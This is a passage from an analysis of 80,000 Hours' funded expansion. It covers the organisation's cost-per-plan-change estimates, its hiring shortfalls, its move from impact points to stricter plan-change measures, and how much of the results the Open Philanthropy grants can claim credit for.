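He argued that advising was the bottleneck. The audience was growing quickly, but readers rarely made the most valuable career changes without some personal contact, and 80,000 Hours had only two advisers. It wanted more advisers for its "tier 1" applicants, roughly the top fifth when ranked by their chance of entering a priority career, their focus on social impact and how much advice could help them. A typical tier 1 applicant had studied computer science at a leading university, had read about AI safety and wanted help getting into a relevant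 graduate programme.

Todd estimated that about 10% of the waiting list was tier 1. But when 80,000 Hours invited 2,098 people on the list to apply, 23% did, and it rated 16% of those applications tier 1. That is about 77 people, or under 4% of those invited. Many of those invited had probably waited so long that they no longer needed advice. 80,000 Hours also had 210,000 newsletter subscribers to whom it had not promoted the service, so there was a strong case for hiring one or two more advisers, though the case for ten depended on the audience continuing to grow.

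80,000 Hours set out what it expected from one additional adviser:

- An adviser has about 900 hours a year for advising, enough for 300 tier 1 applicants at three hours each.
- Finding those applicants, and running and managing the larger team, brings the full cost to about 2.3 years of labour, or $350,000.
- The return is about 1,000 plan-change (IASPC) points over three years, with a range of 300 to 3,000.

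That works out at $350 per point, somewhat better than the historical average of about $450. The central estimate was much less cautious than it appeared. 80,000 Hours started from a past rate of 1.9 points per hour, which gives 1,710 points, and reduced that total because the sample was small. But its own table for the same advising in 2014–2016 shows 1.3 points per hour, which gives only about 1,170. The rate also includes plan changes that the website helped cause. 80,000 Hours suggested dividing by two or three to isolate the effect of advising.

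If everything went well, 80,000 Hours hoped to record 10,000 points a year within five years, up from about 2,000 in 2018. It gave a range of 3,000 to 30,000.

### The risks it listed

Like Open Philanthropy, Todd raised concerns about the tone of 80,000 Hours' articles and the difficulty of claiming credit. He also listed several other ways in which expansion could fail or do harm. Bringing more people into a small field can make it harder to coordinate, especially if the newcomers have worse judgement than the people already there. 80,000 Hours appealed mostly to people under 30, while many critics thought its priority fields had a greater shortage of senior staff. It might also run out of tier 1 applicants, in which case it could stop hiring, but a fall in the quality of advising would be harder to notice because results take years to appear.

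Other risks concerned the team. Making five hires a year would take about 20% of each team leader's time, and Todd thought that hiring much faster would endanger the culture. Nobody knew whether the managers could run an organisation of 25. People with the right skills were rare and usually had other good options. Todd named this and a shortage of tier 1 applicants as two of the most likely limits on long-term growth.

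### Plan and outcome

80,000 Hours published its detailed metrics for 2019 in a full review in April 2020 (80,000 Hours, 2020). Its later summaries describe 2019 mainly by comparing it with other years.

| | 2018 result | 2019 plan | 2019 result | 2020 plan | 2020 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12.6 FTE, including 10 full-time | 5.9 more FTE | About 13 FTE in the core team (inferred) | 4.5 more FTE, later cut to 2.5 | 14 FTE in the core team, a net gain of about 1 |
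| Advising | 217 people | 100–400 people | Not in later summaries | A target for calls, number not in the summary | Below target |
| Podcast and articles | 34 episodes, 58 pieces in all | About 30 episodes, 50 pieces in all | Not in later summaries | Continue all programmes | 64% more content, from 30% more input |
| Podcast audience | 15,000 subscribers | 23,000 subscribers | Not in later summaries | No target in the summary | Half the listening time of 2022 |
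| Plan changes | 1,713 points, against a target of 2,200 | 600–4,000 points, with a goal of 1,500 | Fewer produced than in 2017 | More than in 2019 | 11 net new top plan changes and 188 criteria-based ones |

The figure of 14 for December 2020 is 80,000 Hours' own count of its "core team", which probably leaves out most freelancers. The fair comparison is therefore with the ten full-time staff of 2018. By that measure the team grew by about four in two years, compared with the 10.4 FTE in the plan. The estimate for 2019 is the 2020 figure minus the net gain during 2020.

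Hiring began well in 2019. By April a researcher and an adviser had accepted offers, though neither would start until late in the year, and a job board manager had joined on a 12-month contract. 80,000 Hours also moved from San Francisco to London that year. It expected every employee to lose several weeks to the move, and Todd spent perhaps 200 hours on the new office.

80,000 Hours' public list *Our mistakes* explains most of the shortfall in 2020. The operations team hired nobody in two rounds, in late 2019 and early 2020. It had looked for experience as an office manager or personal assistant, but later decided that general ability and commitment to the mission mattered more, and made a hire using those criteria in September 2020. The technology team tried out contractors when, in hindsight, it should have recruited a developer. It made an offer after a hiring round in October 2020, but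 the candidate did not accept.

None of these failures came from a lack of money. Todd called the missed hiring target one of the bigger mistakes of the year, but he also thought the recent hires were better than expected. 80,000 Hours said it would rather miss a target than make a mediocre hire. That is a reasonable policy, but it means a larger grant could not have produced a larger team on schedule.

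The team reached 25 FTE by December 2022, about a year later than originally planned. Todd's next plan, from November 2020, was to add 4.5 FTE in 2021 and 7.5 in 2022. The plan would have brought the team to 26, so 80,000 Hours came close to meeting it.

Online output grew more easily than the team. In 2020, 80,000 Hours released about 26% more content per unit of input than the year before, if the 64% and 30% figures are comparable. The job board also grew. The plan in 2018 was to double its listings from about 100 a month to 200. Gertler (2020), in *EA Organization Updates*, reported more than 170 new roles in December 2019 alone, along with the most popular podcast episode up to then, an interview with the philosopher David Chalmers. One month's figure doesn't establish a trend, but 80,000 Hours also said it had expanded the board that year, almost entirely with jobs outside effective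 altruism organisations.

Advising, which was central to the case for expansion, grew more slowly than planned, and most of its growth came after 2020. The organisation held three times as many one-on-one calls in 2022 as in 2020, while podcast listening time doubled (80,000 Hours, 2023). In 2020, 80,000 Hours merged advising and headhunting into one team because the two overlapped. Headhunting later lapsed, and 80,000 Hours restarted it between 2023 and mid-2025 under the name "sourcing".

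### Why 80,000 Hours changed its measure

80,000 Hours dropped the points system in 2019. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some said it had played a much smaller role than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the impact of the recorded changes by a factor of two.

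80,000 Hours then checked its own records and concluded that it had too readily believed it had changed the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when that person already knew others in effective altruism who could have had the same influence. Five changes that it had rated 100 or higher failed the new standard, and it had recorded only 21 at that level by the end of 2018.

When 80,000 Hours brought a career move forward by two years, it had also failed to allow properly for the skills and contacts the person would have gained in that time anyway. Staff had rated similar cases differently, and many donors had never found the points useful.

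80,000 Hours prepared its 2019 review in November, and Open Philanthropy recommended the second grant three months later. One of the funder's staff had therefore found the overstatement before the award, and Open Philanthropy still went ahead.

Two systems replaced the points:

- **Top plan changes** are the few cases that account for most of the expected value. Staff investigate each one in depth and no longer take it at face value when someone credits 80,000 Hours with a new direction.
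- **Criteria-based plan changes** cover many more people and are quicker to rate. In the 2022 user survey, a person counted if they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours.

The 11 top plan changes of 2020 (12 additions minus one removal) look similar to the ten changes rated 100 in 2018, but they had to pass a stricter test. The 188 criteria-based changes have no counterpart in the old system, which graded people by expected impact instead of using a single threshold. Halving the old figures would not make them comparable, because Cotra's factor of two was an average of errors that varied from case to case.

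80,000 Hours also put more effort into finding plan changes at some times than at others. In 2018, it removed several survey appeals from its website, and responses fell from 6,680 to 3,909. From April to November 2019, it had no newsletter sign-up on its homepage, which cut new subscriptions by about 40%. Subscribers are much more likely to fill in the impact survey, so the survey probably missed some changes from that period.

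### Fewer plan changes than in 2017

Todd believed that 80,000 Hours had produced fewer plan changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, and found this disappointing given the larger budget. He also lowered his estimate of plan changes per FTE by 20% for 2018–2019 and raised it for 2016–2017.

Todd's leading hypothesis was that 80,000 Hours had reached a large new audience between 2015 and 2017, including many people who were ready to change careers and needed only a little help, and that further gains were harder after that. Web traffic fits this explanation, since it rose 80% in 2017 and stayed flat in 2018. But the evidence gives it only limited support, because 80,000 Hours also lost a member of the advising team for six months in 2018 and spent more time on hiring, and neither change was related to the audience.

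He expected plan changes per FTE to hold steady or fall moderately from then on. If so, growth would have to come from hiring, the part of the plan that had gone worst.

### How one change earned its credit

The 2018 review includes the example of Cullen, a law student whose case shows how much depended on a single judgement. Cullen was already interested in effective altruism, but planned either to earn money in corporate law and donate it, or to work on environmental or prison law. In 2017 Cullen applied for advice, and the adviser, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to several people in the field. This led to an internship and then a job at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Cullen planned to join OpenAI as a policy researcher after finishing at Harvard.

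80,000 Hours gave this as an example of a change rated 100. Cullen estimated a less than 5% chance of being on the same path without 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours thought this estimate was probably too low, but still considered the path quite unlikely without its help.

Suppose the new career was worth 100 units more than the old one. If there was a 5% chance that Cullen would have found it anyway, 80,000 Hours gets credit for 95 units. If the chance was 50%, it gets credit for only 50, even though Cullen's career is the same. Cullen's existing interest in effective altruism makes the higher chance more plausible, because others in the community might have suggested AI policy later. But there is a clear record of who made the suggestion and the introductions, which many plan changes lack. 80,000 Hours did not name the five changes that failed its new standard, so this one may well have passed.

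Whatever the right figure, neither grant paid for it. The advice came in 2017, more than a year before the first award.

### What the two grants can take credit for

The same delay affects most of the plan changes from 2019 and 2020. On average, 1.2 years passed between someone receiving advice and 80,000 Hours rating their change 100, and it could take more than three. The true average is probably longer, since slower changes were not yet in the records. An adviser who accepted an offer in early 2019 and started late that year was therefore unlikely to produce many top plan changes before 2021. Most of the 11 recorded in 2020 probably began with work done before the first grant, though the grants may have paid for later advice that helped some of these people follow through.

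General support makes it even harder to connect the grants to results, because other donors were funding the same work. Credit depends on what would have happened without the grants, so it would be wrong to divide the results according to each donor's share of the funding.

80,000 Hours forecast that it would record about 950 points in 2019 even if it shrank to one person who kept the website running and recorded plan changes, and about 1,800 if it kept growing. By its own estimate, more than half of that year's points would have come from past work. The forecast understates the value of a year's spending because it leaves out later results, but it shows that the 2019 total could provide little evidence about the first grant.

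The planned budgets show more clearly what the money was for. 80,000 Hours expected to spend $6.62 million over 2019 and 2020 with full expansion, or $5.86 million if it hired no one beyond the roughly 3.7 FTE already offered jobs. The further hires therefore accounted for about 11% of the total. Higher salaries, the London office and $304,000 in moving costs had already more than doubled the 2019 budget compared with 2018. Most of the first grant therefore went towards keeping, paying and housing a team that was largely in place, although some of the early job offers may have depended on the grant.

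The clearest effect of the grants was to give 80,000 Hours more time. Open Philanthropy made no further award until 2022, so money from 2019 and 2020 probably helped to pay for the hiring that finally succeeded in 2021. By mid-2022 the reserves were lower than 80,000 Hours wanted. Salaries rose 15% that year instead of the budgeted 7%, and it had not expected to spend more on its office, so it had to raise money again.
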